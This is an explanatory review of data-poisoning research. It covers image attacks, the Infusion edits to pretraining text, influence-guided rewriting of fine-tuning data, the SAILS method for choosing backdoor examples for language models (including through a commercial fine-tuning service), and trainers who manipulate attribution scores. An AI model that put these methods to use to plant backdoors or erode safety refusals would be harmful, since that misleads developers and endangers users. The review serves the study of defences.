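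The victim's random crops and flips were a bigger obstacle, cutting the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied similar random changes while designing the images, the rate rose back to 91%. The attacker therefore has to guess what kind of processing the victim uses, but not the particular crops.

### How many images, and which architectures

In most CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker altered 1% of the training set, or 500 images. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, 0.1% was usually enough. Altering 0.05%, with each colour value changed by at most 8 out of 255, succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18, a common image network. Unlike Koh and Liang's changes, these are large enough to survive rounding to 8 bits. The attack took less than four hours of GPU computing and used a trained model that anyone can download.

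These percentages understate the attacker's control over the data. All the altered images come from a single class, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 0.1% of the dataset is about the size of one class. Altering that many images means altering nearly every picture of a Labrador, for example, which requires much more control than uploading a few.

Geiping and colleagues tested whether the attack worked on other architectures by designing images on one set of surrogates and training three kinds of network on those images. Each figure below is the success rate over 100 trials on CIFAR-10, with 500 altered images and changes of at most 8 steps.

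| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Images designed on ResNet-18 worked nearly as well on MobileNet-V2, a fairly similar architecture, but mostly failed on VGG11. Adding more copies of ResNet-18 didn't help on VGG11. Adding two VGG11 surrogates raised the success rate from 7% to 35%, but VGG11 was then no longer an unseen architecture. Using several surrogates helps an attacker who can list the likely architectures, but judging by the table, it probably helps little if the list omits the right one.

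*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested six poisoning attacks under the same conditions. Gradient matching had an average success rate of 26% across the same three architectures, and none of the other attacks exceeded 3%. Among attacks on networks with frozen layers, the strongest succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had the victim's frozen network, and 8.5% of the time without it.

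Geiping and colleagues also reduced the attacker's training data by training the surrogate on a random part of ImageNet and the victim on another random part. The attack succeeded 80% of the time when each part was half the dataset and 60% when each was 30%. Each figure comes from five runs, so they differ by only one success. The attacker still used the same dataset as the victim, which is easier than collecting similar photographs elsewhere.

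### The test on Google's AutoML

Google's Cloud AutoML trained an image classifier on any dataset a customer uploaded, without revealing the model's details. To test an attack on it, Geiping and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and altered Labrador photographs so that a model trained on them would classify a particular picture of an otter as a Labrador. They then uploaded nearly 950,000 ImageNet photographs, including the altered ones, and had the service train a model five times.

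"Labrador" was the model's first answer for the otter in one run out of five, and among its first five answers in every run. Elsewhere the paper counts only a wrong first answer as a success, which makes the success rate here 20%, for a single target image. The attack also needed larger changes than before, up to 32 steps per colour value instead of 8 or 16.

Geiping and colleagues call the test black-box because the attacker didn't know the model's architecture, training algorithm or parameters. The attacker had almost every other advantage: a surrogate trained on the complete clean ImageNet, the source of nearly all the photographs in the upload; the exact target image; and the ability to alter about as many photographs as one class contains. The test shows that keeping the model secret isn't enough to prevent poisoning. It provides little evidence about an attacker who would have to guess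 what data the customer holds.

### Easy and hard target images

An attack's success rate also depends on which images the attacker wants misclassified. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to try to have each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes misclassified as each of the nine other classes, training eight models per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks were close to average. About 59% of the attacks worked every time, and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

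To predict which images would be hard to attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 models on clean data and recorded how often each model classified an image correctly during training. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time for the 50 planes that the models classified correctly most consistently, compared with 93.83% for the 50 least consistent. Some of that gap is not due to poisoning. Across all ten classes, the clean model already gave the attacker's intended answer in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and class. Xu and colleagues excluded these from a finer analysis, but the 93.83% appears to include such cases.

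In a smaller test, raising the share of altered images from 1% to 5% increased the success rate on hard target images only from 64% to 73%, while attacks on easy ones succeeded 70% of the time with only 0.1% altered. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the images that the prediction method rated easiest to attack were sometimes the hardest.

Xu and colleagues recommend judging an attack by its success on the hardest images instead of on a random selection. That is a fair test for an attacker with one fixed goal, such as getting a particular bag past a scanner. But an attacker who would accept any of a thousand errors can pick an easy one, so a defender also has to consider the easiest images. Finding an easy image also takes some knowledge. The consistency measure requires training many models on the clean data, while a second measure, the smallest single gradient step that makes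 a clean model misclassify the image as the attacker wants, requires only that model's parameters.

All these rates assume an attacker who knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings. Xu and colleagues chose that setting because attacks perform much worse through surrogates, so the rate for hard images would probably be below 47.28% for an attacker who has only a surrogate.

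## A proxy model in place of the target: editing pretraining data

*Infusion*, a 2026 attack by Rosser and colleagues, extends to text and to larger training sets the method Koh and Liang used to alter training photographs. It targets pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of documents. The attacker edits a few existing documents in the collection and adds no new ones.

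In this threat model, the attacker has white-box access to a proxy model (also called a surrogate), has a representative sample of the training data, and can edit 100 to 200 documents, but never sees the target model. The proxy could be a model with published parameters.

### Selecting and editing the documents

The attacker first chooses a measurement f to raise. For a photograph, f could be the log of the probability that the model gives to a wrong class. The attack then has three steps:

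1. Approximate the Hessian at the proxy's parameters.
2. Score every available training document by its influence on f, and take the 100 with the most negative scores.
3. Follow the gradient in small steps to find the edits that should raise f the most, pulling back any edit that strays too far from the original.

The attacker wants to raise f, so a negative score marks a document that works against the desired behaviour. In the image experiments, editing these documents worked better than editing random documents, those with the most positive scores, those with the largest absolute scores, or those last in the training order.

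The third step uses Koh and Liang's formula for altering a photograph, with f in place of the test loss. Koh and Liang retrained the last layer after every small edit. Retraining a whole network that often would take a lot of compute, so Infusion computes all its edits at one saved set of parameters.

Infusion approximates the Hessian with EK-FAC, which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied to large language models. EK-FAC handles one layer at a time. The gradient for a layer's parameters is the product of two lists of numbers, the layer's inputs a and the loss gradient s at its outputs. If a and s vary independently, the layer's curvature matrix splits into two much smaller matrices, the average of aaᵀ and the average of ssᵀ, which can be inverted separately. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full matrix has about 69 billion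 entries and the two small ones have 262,144 each.

In practice a and s are not independent, and EK-FAC corrects part of the resulting error. It keeps the directions given by the two small matrices but re-estimates the curvature along each one as the average squared size of the real gradients in that direction. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) points out that the method still misses any curvature that links two directions, because the directions themselves don't change. Like the Hessian itself, these quantities are averages, so an attacker can estimate them from the fair sample of the data that the threat model allows.

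### Results on photographs

In the main experiment, Rosser and colleagues trained an image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and edited 100 of them (0.2%). They ran 2,000 trials, pairing each of 200 test photographs with each of the ten classes as the target. The probability of the target class rose in every trial, by 23 percentage points on average, but the size of the increase varied widely (standard deviation 28 points).

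The target class was the model's first choice in 10% of trials before the attack and 37% afterwards. The 10% comes from the design, because one of the ten classes is always the model's first choice before the attack. In the other 1,800 trials, the attack changed the answer to the target class 547 times, or 30%.

The attack always raised the probability of the target class, but it changed the answer less than a third of the time. On average, it multiplied the odds of the target class by about 170. That would raise a class from a probability of 0.1% to about 15%, which is a large increase but usually not enough to overtake the right answer.

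Replacing the computed edits with random noise had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits matters. A much cruder attack inserts copies of the test photograph labelled with the target class. The paper's abstract describes Infusion as competitive with inserting a small number of these copies, but in the appendix's paired comparison, direct insertion raised the target class's probability more. Infusion is harder to spot, though, because the attacker doesn't change any labels and the test photograph never appears in the training data.

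### Ciphers and children's stories

The attack was weaker on transformers, the networks behind language models. Rosser and colleagues trained small transformers to apply a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places (the shift) further along the alphabet. The prompt states the shift. The attack edited 100 of 30,000 training examples (0.33%, incorrectly given in the paper as 0.03%) to make the model use a different shift. In one example with a 29-letter alphabet, the prompt asked for a shift of 16 and the attacker wanted 9. The answer for 9 gained more than any other wrong answer, but the model remained confident in the right one.

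With the ordinary 26-letter alphabet, the attack did better when the two shifts differed by an even number. Rosser and colleagues suggest this is because such networks often represent letters as positions around a circle, measured at several frequencies. One frequency on a circle of 26 positions separates only odd positions from even ones, so it can't distinguish two shifts that differ by an even number. On a circle of 29 positions, every frequency separates every pair of shifts because 29 is prime, and attacks on the 29-letter alphabet were less successful throughout. Infusion seems to work best where the model already comes close to confusing the two answers, and the researchers conclude that it mainly amplifies what a model has already learned.

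The third target was a language model with 8 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of 2.12 million short children's stories. The attacker wanted the model to predict one animal in place of the correct one, such as "cat" instead of "bee". The measurement f is the log-probability of "cat" minus that of "bee", summed over every place in a set of validation stories where the correct word is "bee".

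Text can't change gradually as a pixel can, so the attack replaces each token (a word or part of a word) with a set of weights over all 50,257 tokens in the model's vocabulary. At first all the weight is on the original token. Gradient steps then move some of it to other tokens, while a constraint stops the weights from spreading too thinly. After 30 rounds, the attack puts the token with the largest weight in each position. This changed about 19 tokens in each story, or 10% of the text. In one story edited to promote "cat" over "bee", the attack removed the word "cat" and inserted "bee" and "hive", so a check for unusually frequent use of "cat" would have missed the edit.

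Rosser and colleagues tried all 90 ordered pairs of different animals from a list of ten. On average, f rose by 42 (standard deviation 40), but f is a sum over many places in the stories, so very small changes at each one can produce that rise. The target animal gained significantly more probability than the eight animals not involved, but it overtook the correct animal in only about 0.1% of places. They list several likely reasons for this, including a less accurate influence estimate, the difficulty of editing discrete tokens, and the fact that 100 documents make up a much smaller share of the data.

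### How the experiments compare with the threat model

In the main experiments, the attacker used the target model itself as the proxy, computing the edits on a saved copy. Training then resumed from that copy with the edited data. The 30% success rate on photographs therefore applies to an attacker who knows the target's parameters.

Only the transfer test used two different models. Rosser and colleagues computed edits on a ResNet and trained a simpler convolutional network on the edited data, then did the same in the other direction. The two models also used different optimisers, but both trained on CIFAR-10, so the attacker still had the target's training set. The researchers warn that attackers could compute edits on public models and use them against private models trained on similar data. The transfer test supports the concern that edits can work across different models, but it did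 not test models trained on data that was only similar.

The published results of this test also make transfer look stronger than it was. The attack tried three photographs for each pair of true class and target class, and the heatmaps show only the best result of the three. An attack that worked on one photograph in five would appear to succeed for about half the pairs. The paper does describe transfer as inconsistent.

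In the threat model, the attacker has a representative sample of the data, but in the experiments the attacker had all of it. Infusion ranked all 45,000 training photographs and edited the 100 most useful, the top 0.2%. To edit 100 photographs, an attacker with a tenth of the data would have to use the top 2% of that sample. This would probably weaken the attack, since photographs with more negative scores produced larger effects.

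In a real pretraining collection, editing 100 documents could also require access to 100 different websites, because the ranking determines which documents must be edited. An outsider can add text more easily than rewrite it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies attackers who add content to other people's web pages, and tracks whether that content survives the crawling and filtering that turn web pages into training data.

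Timing also helped the attacker. The image classifier trained on clean photographs for nine epochs (passes through the data) and on the edited ones only in the tenth. When the researchers started from earlier checkpoints and so trained longer on edited data, the effect generally shrank. They explain that the influence formula is a first-order estimate at one set of parameters, and that a longer run gives the model more chance to recover. A developer who collects a poisoned dataset would normally train on it from the beginning, and the attack did worst in that case.

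On TinyStories, the edits were confined to the 64,000 stories used in the last 1,000 training steps. The attacker in the threat model doesn't control the training order, but this experiment relied on knowing it. An attacker who chose 100 stories without knowing the order would expect only about three to fall in those steps. Rosser and colleagues acknowledge that they have no good evidence that the attack would survive a full pretraining run or the later stages of training.

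### An attack that survives training from scratch

Another attack on pretraining does survive a full run. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, consider a data owner who wants to know whether somebody has trained a model on her dataset. She chooses a secret prompt made of random tokens and a secret response, neither of which appears in the data. She then uses gradient matching, the method of Geiping and colleagues, to write passages that push a model towards giving that response to the prompt. The researchers computed the passages on one trained model and inserted them into the training data of another, which they trained from scratch with different random starting parameters. The passages made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

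The attack also worked between models of different sizes, from 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Four secrets, each with a one-token response, were tested on the smallest model. The table shows the probability of getting a result at least as good by chance.

| Model used to write the passages | Probability by chance | Secret tokens in the target's top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 of 4 |
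| 360 million parameters | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 of 4 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 of 4 |

Bouaziz and colleagues report the probabilities, and the counts in the last column follow from them, given a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens. The probabilities are tiny because a random token has a 0.02% chance of being in the top ten. One success out of four is enough for the data owner, who only needs evidence that someone used her data, but it would be a poor result for an attacker who wants to control what the model writes.

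This attack had an easier goal than Infusion did. A model has no established response to a string of random tokens, so the passages don't have to overcome anything it has learned. A model trained on children's stories, by contrast, has probably learned to predict "bee" after a mention of a hive. The passages are also gibberish, and a standard quality filter flagged all of them. Infusion's edits are less conspicuous, but the evidence that they work comes mostly from the end of training. Neither study shows that inconspicuous edits to training text can change a model's established behaviour after a full pretraining run.

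### Rewriting influential examples in fine-tuning

Infusion uses influence functions both to select documents and to decide how to change them, so its weak results on text could come from either step. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) helps to separate the two, because the researchers selected examples by influence but chose the new text by its meaning. They studied fine-tuning, a later stage in which a language model learns from instructions paired with good responses. They wanted to change the model's abstention, meaning how it declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

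They took 64,000 fine-tuning examples and four public models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked the examples by how much each one influenced the model's probability of abstaining on 300 unanswerable questions. They then changed 1,600 examples from one end of the ranking and fine-tuned the model again from the start. In some runs they deleted the examples or doubled their weight. In others they kept each instruction and replaced the response with a stock refusal or a stock promise to comply.

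Deleting examples or doubling their weight had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting them worked much better. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after 1,600 responses were replaced with refusals. "Helpful" examples are those scored as encouraging abstention, and "harmful" ones are those scored as discouraging it.

| Model | No change | Random examples | Most helpful | Most harmful |
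|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The models also refused more questions that they should have answered, but overall accuracy stayed close to where it had been.

The influence scores were more useful for finding examples to rewrite than for choosing examples to delete or reweight. This is strange because the formula predicts what happens when an example gets slightly more or less weight, so the scores should be most reliable for deleting and reweighting. The formula doesn't describe rewriting. Yet rewriting worked at both ends of the ranking, and on the smallest model, ranking by the absolute value of the score also did well. The scores seem to identify examples that are relevant to a behaviour without reliably predicting how those examples affect it.

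This suggests that Infusion's selection of documents by influence is sounder than its use of the same formula to compute the edits. The comparison is rough, because Luo and colleagues replaced whole responses in 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, while Infusion changed about 19 tokens in each of 100 stories. A developer who read Luo and colleagues' data would also probably notice hundreds of instructions followed by nothing but a promise to comply.

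Choosing which examples to edit helped less consistently when the aim was to make a model unsafe. Luo and colleagues ranked examples by their influence on the refusal of harmful requests and replaced 1,600 responses with promises to comply. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the safety score of OLMo2-7B fell from 0.84 to 0.42 when they rewrote the examples ranked most helpful, and to 0.63 when they rewrote random ones. On a set of prompts designed to get around safety training, rewriting random examples did the most damage, lowering the score from 0.69 to 0.52. An attacker who can rewrite that much data may not need to rank the examples.

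The study also tested OLMo2-1B as a surrogate. Rankings computed on it generally still beat random selection for choosing which examples to rewrite for the other three models. This is better evidence for a proxy than Infusion's transfer test, because the models came from different families and the method worked on text. But the attacker again had the complete training set, and the ranking only had to pick out relevant examples, which is easier than finding exact edits that will work on another model.

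Refusal may also be an unusually easy behaviour to change. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reported trying to remove seven behaviours that a 7-billion-parameter model showed after fine-tuning on about 25,000 examples. For each behaviour, they deleted the 10% or 25% of examples that various attribution methods, including EK-FAC, held most responsible. Except for refusal, this rarely worked better than deleting random examples. Editing the text could also fail, since the model used bold just as often after they removed the bold formatting from the training data. They suspect that most of these behaviours were already present before fine-tuning, which only brought them out. Luo and colleagues tested only abstention and safety refusal, both forms of declining to answer, so their results may not extend to other behaviours.

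Rosser and Lee also compared selection methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave harmful answers to 19% of unrelated test questions. Deleting 6,000 examples at random lowered this to 14%, and deleting the 6,000 with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered it to 12%. When another language model read the examples and chose which to delete, the rate fell to zero. Risky financial advice is easy to recognise, so this was a favourable test for the language model. Luo and colleagues found that influence scores beat seven other ways of selecting examples, but none of the seven involved a language model reading them. An attacker who can read the training data may therefore be able to choose examples just as well without seeing any model's parameters.

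## Choosing poisoned fine-tuning examples with and without model access

An attacker who cannot see inside a model can instead read its training data, or fine-tune the model many times and measure the results. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested the second approach in *Pick Your Poison*.

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so the model seems normal in ordinary use. To create one, the attacker adds a few examples to the data on which somebody else fine-tunes a model. Each example pairs a triggered request with the response the attacker wants. Researchers usually fix the number of poisoned examples and pick the requests at random. Muhamed and colleagues varied only the choice of requests. Across three settings on LLaMA-3-8B, a public language model with 8 billion parameters, the success rate (the share of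 triggered test requests that got the attacker's response) ranged from 3% to 80%.

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) had already found that some poisoned images contribute much more than others. Most research on language models has instead studied how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that this number hardly changes between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models train on far more data. The wide range on LLaMA-3-8B means that the number of poisoned examples is an incomplete measure of the danger.

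### Gradients or outcomes

The white-box attacker in this study has the model's parameters, gradients and activations (the numbers that its layers compute from an input). This attacker can score every candidate example's influence and use the highest-scoring ones. The outcome-only attacker fine-tunes the model on clean data plus a set of poisoned examples and can measure only how well the backdoor works.

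An attacker with outcome feedback doesn't fit the usual labels. A black-box attacker only sends inputs to a finished model, while this attacker also chooses training data and can repeat the training hundreds of times. The attacker doesn't need to know the target model's architecture or parameters, because every training run uses them.

Trying every set is impossible, since 900 candidates form about 10²¹ sets of nine. SAILS, a method from Muhamed and colleagues, trains a small text model on the results of several hundred runs to predict a set's success from its wording. It uses the predictions to make a shortlist, then tests those sets in real runs to find the best one.

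### Precision loss and additivity loss

Muhamed and colleagues distinguish two reasons influence scores can select a weak set. Precision loss is error in the individual scores. Additivity loss comes from summing the scores, which ignores interactions between examples even if every score is exact.

The one-parameter model with data 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows both. Its fit is the mean, 4, and its loss at the test point 5 is 0.5. An attacker wants the fit to be 5 and can add two points, each either 10 or 4.

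| Points added | New fit | Loss at 5 | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 10 | 5.2 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| One 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two 10s | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A 10 and a 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The influence score of a 10 is −6, which predicts that adding one will reduce the loss by 6/4, or 1.5. The real reduction is 0.48, and the difference is precision loss. Correcting the score doesn't help the attacker choose a pair, though. A 10 by itself reduces the loss by 0.48 and a 4 by itself doesn't reduce it, so an attacker who adds up the exact values will choose two 10s, which overshoot the test point and don't reduce the loss at all. The two 10s are redundant, meaning that their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, while the 10 and the 4 are slightly complementary, meaning that their joint effect is slightly larger than the sum.

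Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that either error can lead to the wrong choice of examples even in linear regression. Still, adding up scores often works reasonably well. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that summed scores correlated well with the actual effects of removing groups of examples from several datasets, although the predicted sizes of those effects were often far off.

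Both errors were large on LLaMA-3-8B. To measure precision loss, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the model with each candidate as the only poisoned example and compared the results with the ranking from TRAK, the attribution method that uses shortened gradients. The rank correlations in the three settings were 0.52, 0.23 and −0.17, so in the last setting TRAK tended to rank weaker examples higher. To isolate additivity loss, they used measured effects instead of scores. In one setting, the four examples that worked best individually succeeded 49% of the time when used together. A set built one example at a time, with a fine-tuning run to test every possible addition, reached 76%. Four copies of the best single example never succeeded.

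More accurate scores for single examples cannot remove additivity loss, but an attacker with gradients can also estimate interactions between examples. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) add a term for each pair of examples, which lowers a candidate's score if it would change the model in much the same way as those already chosen. They used the method for ordinary data selection rather than poisoning, choosing 5% of about 270,000 fine-tuning examples for Llama-3.1-8B. Over seven tasks, the model averaged 63.0 with random examples, 57.3 with the examples that had the best individual influence scores, and 66.9 with examples chosen using the interaction term.

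### How much outcome feedback gains

In the three main settings, the attacker wants the model to refuse harmless requests, to answer with a destructive command, or to agree to harmful requests. The smaller version of each experiment mixed two to five poisoned examples, drawn from a pool of 800 or 900, with 100 or 200 clean ones.

| Method | Fine-tuning runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
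|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best influence method in each setting | 10 | 42% | 58% | 41% | 47% |
| TRAK combined with a similarity measure | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

The paper reports a headline gain of 30 percentage points over the strongest influence methods, but this compares 1,500 runs with 10. When both use 1,500 runs, the gain is 21 points. Even that may overstate the gain, because the SAILS row shows the best of several search variants in each setting, and two variants reported for all three settings average only about 72% and 73%.

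With 1,500 runs, the influence-guided attacker did no better on average than one who tried random sets, but influence scores were more useful when the attacker could do only a few runs. On SmolLM-360M, a much smaller model, TRAK reached 36% with 10 runs, which is too few to train a useful predictor. TRAK reached 54% with 1,500 runs, while SAILS reached 68% with about 370.

The influence-guided attacker in these comparisons also tests sets with real runs, so it has both kinds of access and still does worse, perhaps only because it uses the outcomes badly. A better test is to give the SAILS predictor the model's activations as well as the outcomes. Muhamed and colleagues tried this with two other kinds of predictor. With about 500 measured outcomes, the sets these predictors ranked highest were only slightly better, if at all, than those chosen from the text alone.

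Choosing from more candidates made the influence-guided attack worse. When the pool for SmolLM grew from 900 examples to 50,000, the sets that TRAK selected had higher scores, but their success rate fell from 36% to 16%. The success rate for SAILS rose from 60% to 68%. Its predictor has the same weakness in principle, because a sufficiently aggressive search finds sets whose success it overestimates. The final real fine-tuning runs are meant to detect those sets.

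These results don't settle what the best white-box attack could do, because Muhamed and colleagues didn't test two methods that differentiate through the entire training run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does this to calculate influence exactly. Its predictions of how removing a random 1% of the fine-tuning data would affect Gemma-2B, another language model, had a correlation of 0.97 with the real results, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses the same kind of calculation to alter training images directly, and lowered an image classifier's accuracy by 14 points, compared with less than one point for an earlier attack. Both methods require the training data and the details of the training run.

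Scores that need less compute are improving too. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts and checked whether attribution methods could find the documents that had taught them. TRAK found about 90% of the documents when each fact had one, but less than 10% when each fact had 50. One cause is that the usual loss has a near-zero gradient for any word the model already predicts confidently, including the words that state the fact. Using a loss without this property and scoring each document by its few most influential words raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. The paper appeared a month after *Pick Your Poison*, and nobody has yet reported whether these changes help an attacker choose poisoned examples.

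### Larger runs, other models and a fine-tuning service

An attacker can collect most of the outcomes with little compute. Muhamed and colleagues trained the predictor on about 1,500 small runs of three minutes each. They then used it to choose sets for 40-minute runs with more clean data, more poisoned examples and twice as many passes through the data. After ten of these larger runs, SAILS averaged 69% over the three settings. The strongest sets built with TRAK averaged 49%, and the best of 120 random sets, which take about as much compute as SAILS, averaged 52%. SAILS led TRAK by 32 points for refusal but only 2 for compliance. Adding a penalty for choosing similar examples brought TRAK within 4 points of SAILS for refusal.

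The chosen sets transferred poorly to other models. Muhamed and colleagues took ten sets selected for LLaMA-3-8B and ten random ones and tried them on nine other models. In each of the three settings, they compared the best selected set for each model with the best random one. The selected set won 16 of the 27 comparisons, little better than chance. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim will fine-tune therefore loses most of the advantage. Knowing the victim's parameters didn't help TRAK either. For every model, TRAK scores computed on some other model produced a stronger set than scores computed on the model itself.

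The test with the least access used Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, through a commercial fine-tuning service. The service accepts training data and lets the customer query the resulting model, but it provides no gradients or activations, so the influence methods cannot run. With two poisoned examples, 200 clean ones and 200 runs, SAILS reached a 72% success rate in the refusal setting. Random sets averaged 16%, and the best of 200 reached 46%. The 72% is somewhat inflated because it is the best test result among ten final sets, which took ten further runs, and repeated training changed the success rate by about 7 points. Although the test covers only one setting, the result is good evidence that hiding a model's parameters doesn't prevent this attack if customers can fine-tune the model.

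### What the outcome-only attacker still needs

This attacker needs access to the model that the victim will fine-tune, either through a copy or through a service that offers it. Transfer between models is weak, which suggests that a similar model is a poor replacement. The attacker also needs a way to get the chosen examples into the victim's data, and SAILS doesn't provide one.

Within each experiment, the attacker's runs used the same clean examples as the victim's, and even the predictor trained on small runs had its shortlist tested on the victim's full data. A real attacker would usually have to substitute auxiliary data, and the study doesn't measure how much that would weaken the attack. Giving the predictor information about the clean data hardly changed its rankings, but the clean data never varied within a setting, so this result is little evidence of how well substitutes would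 work.

When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data without changing the poisoned examples, the attacks failed completely in all three settings under full-batch training, in which every update uses all the examples. Full-batch training makes results repeatable, but developers normally update on small random batches. With small batches, the attack still partly worked after the doubling, and some runs reached 71%.

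Cost is a smaller obstacle, since the 1,500 small runs for one setting took about 76 hours on a single high-end GPU, or roughly $75 to $150 at cloud prices. The same number of 40-minute runs would take 1,000 hours, which is why the transfer from small runs matters. Hundreds of fine-tuning jobs that share nearly all their data might also look suspicious to a provider, although the study didn't examine detection.

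### Testing defences against a selective attacker

Muhamed and colleagues argue that a defence tested only against random or influence-selected examples has been tested against an attacker well below full strength, and that anyone claiming robustness should report how many runs the attacker had. This advice is sound even when the model's parameters are secret.

The range from 3% to 80% probably overstates how much selection usually matters. The researchers deliberately used the smallest number of poisoned examples that gave any appreciable success, because selection can matter most there. In the larger runs, four or fewer examples chosen by gradient similarity never succeeded, but slightly larger sets suddenly did. An attacker who can add many more may do well with a random selection, so a defender should vary both the number of poisoned examples and how the attacker chooses them. Batch size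 also had an effect, which is a reason to repeat the tests with the developer's actual training method and several random seeds.

SAILS also optimises only for attack success. Muhamed and colleagues didn't test the selected sets against data filters or other active defences, or require the examples to look inconspicuous. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's attacks on filtered data had to satisfy such constraints. A set that works best on unfiltered data may be easy for a filter to remove.

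## The party that trains the model and computes the scores

Some attackers want to change the attribution scores, and the party that trains the model and computes the scores is the best placed to do so. It has all six of the things an attacker may know, so it needs no surrogate. In *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, Yadav and colleagues study such a party in a data market, where several vendors supply training data and earn more if their examples have higher influence scores. The trainer colludes with one vendor to raise the scores of that vendor's examples. The paper first appeared in 2024 under a different title and came out at a conference in May 2026.

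The trainer cheats during training by producing a model whose parameters differ from those that honest training would give. It does not change the data or the test set, and it applies the influence formula correctly to the finished model.

The one-parameter model with data 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why this can work. If the trainer sets the parameter to 6 instead of 4, the value honest training gives, the loss at the test point 5 is the same because 4 and 6 are equally far from 5. A buyer who looks only at the test loss therefore cannot tell the two models apart. But the order of the four scores reverses, as it did on the surrogate with a fit of 6.

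### Searching for the parameters

Let t be the example that the trainer wants to promote, and let S be the set of training examples that currently score higher. The attack looks for parameters that minimise

−I(t) + (1/|S|) Σ I(z), summed over all z in S

where I(z) is the influence of z added up over the whole test set. The first term raises the score of t and the second lowers the average score of the examples above it. The new parameters must stay within a distance C of the honest ones, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. A larger C lets the trainer promote more examples but costs more accuracy.

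The search takes 100 gradient steps from a random point within that distance, moves the parameters back within it whenever a step takes them outside, and repeats this from five starting points. Each step requires the gradient of a score that contains an inverse Hessian, and computing that gradient directly takes a lot of memory. The objective has the form v₁ᵀH⁻¹v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are sums of loss gradients. Yadav and colleagues first compute u₁ = H⁻¹v₁ and u₂ = H⁻¹v₂ and hold them fixed. They then differentiate v₁ᵀu₂ + u₁ᵀv₂ − u₁ᵀHu₂, which has the same gradient and no inverse. For a model with 5,000 parameters, this cut memory use from 8 GB to 1.7 GB.

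### Results on three sets of photographs

The models in these experiments are linear classifiers. A frozen, publicly available network turned each photograph into 2,048 features, and the trainer controlled only the layer that classifies them. For each dataset, the researchers picked 50 training photographs at random and tried to move each one to first place in the ranking.

| Dataset | Training photographs | Honest accuracy | Success with at most 3 points of accuracy lost | Success with no limit | Accuracy lost with no limit |
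|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3,680 | 92.2% | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 6,941 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

A simpler attack, which trains the model with extra weight on the chosen photograph, never moved that photograph to first place. The extra weight probably makes the model fit the photograph better, and a well-fitted example has a small gradient and so little influence.

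The success rates are the best over several values of C, but a real trainer could also try several values and keep the best, since it sees the resulting ranks. Losing 3 points of accuracy would increase the number of errors on CIFAR-10 by nearly 30%. But a vendor who never sees the honest model can't compare the two, and may assume the errors come from ordinary training.

Photographs that started near the top or bottom of the ranking were easiest to promote, because their scores shift most when the model's parameters change. A colluding vendor may therefore find its lowest-ranked example easier to promote than an average one.

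The trainer also benefits from knowing the test set. Yadav and colleagues chose the parameters using half of the test photographs, then recomputed the scores on the other half. The attack transferred poorly when the photograph had to rank first, and better as they relaxed the required rank. A buyer could therefore make first place harder to manipulate by scoring the data on fresh test examples, but this would give less protection if the buyer paid for the top few hundred items.

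### Examples that no model can promote

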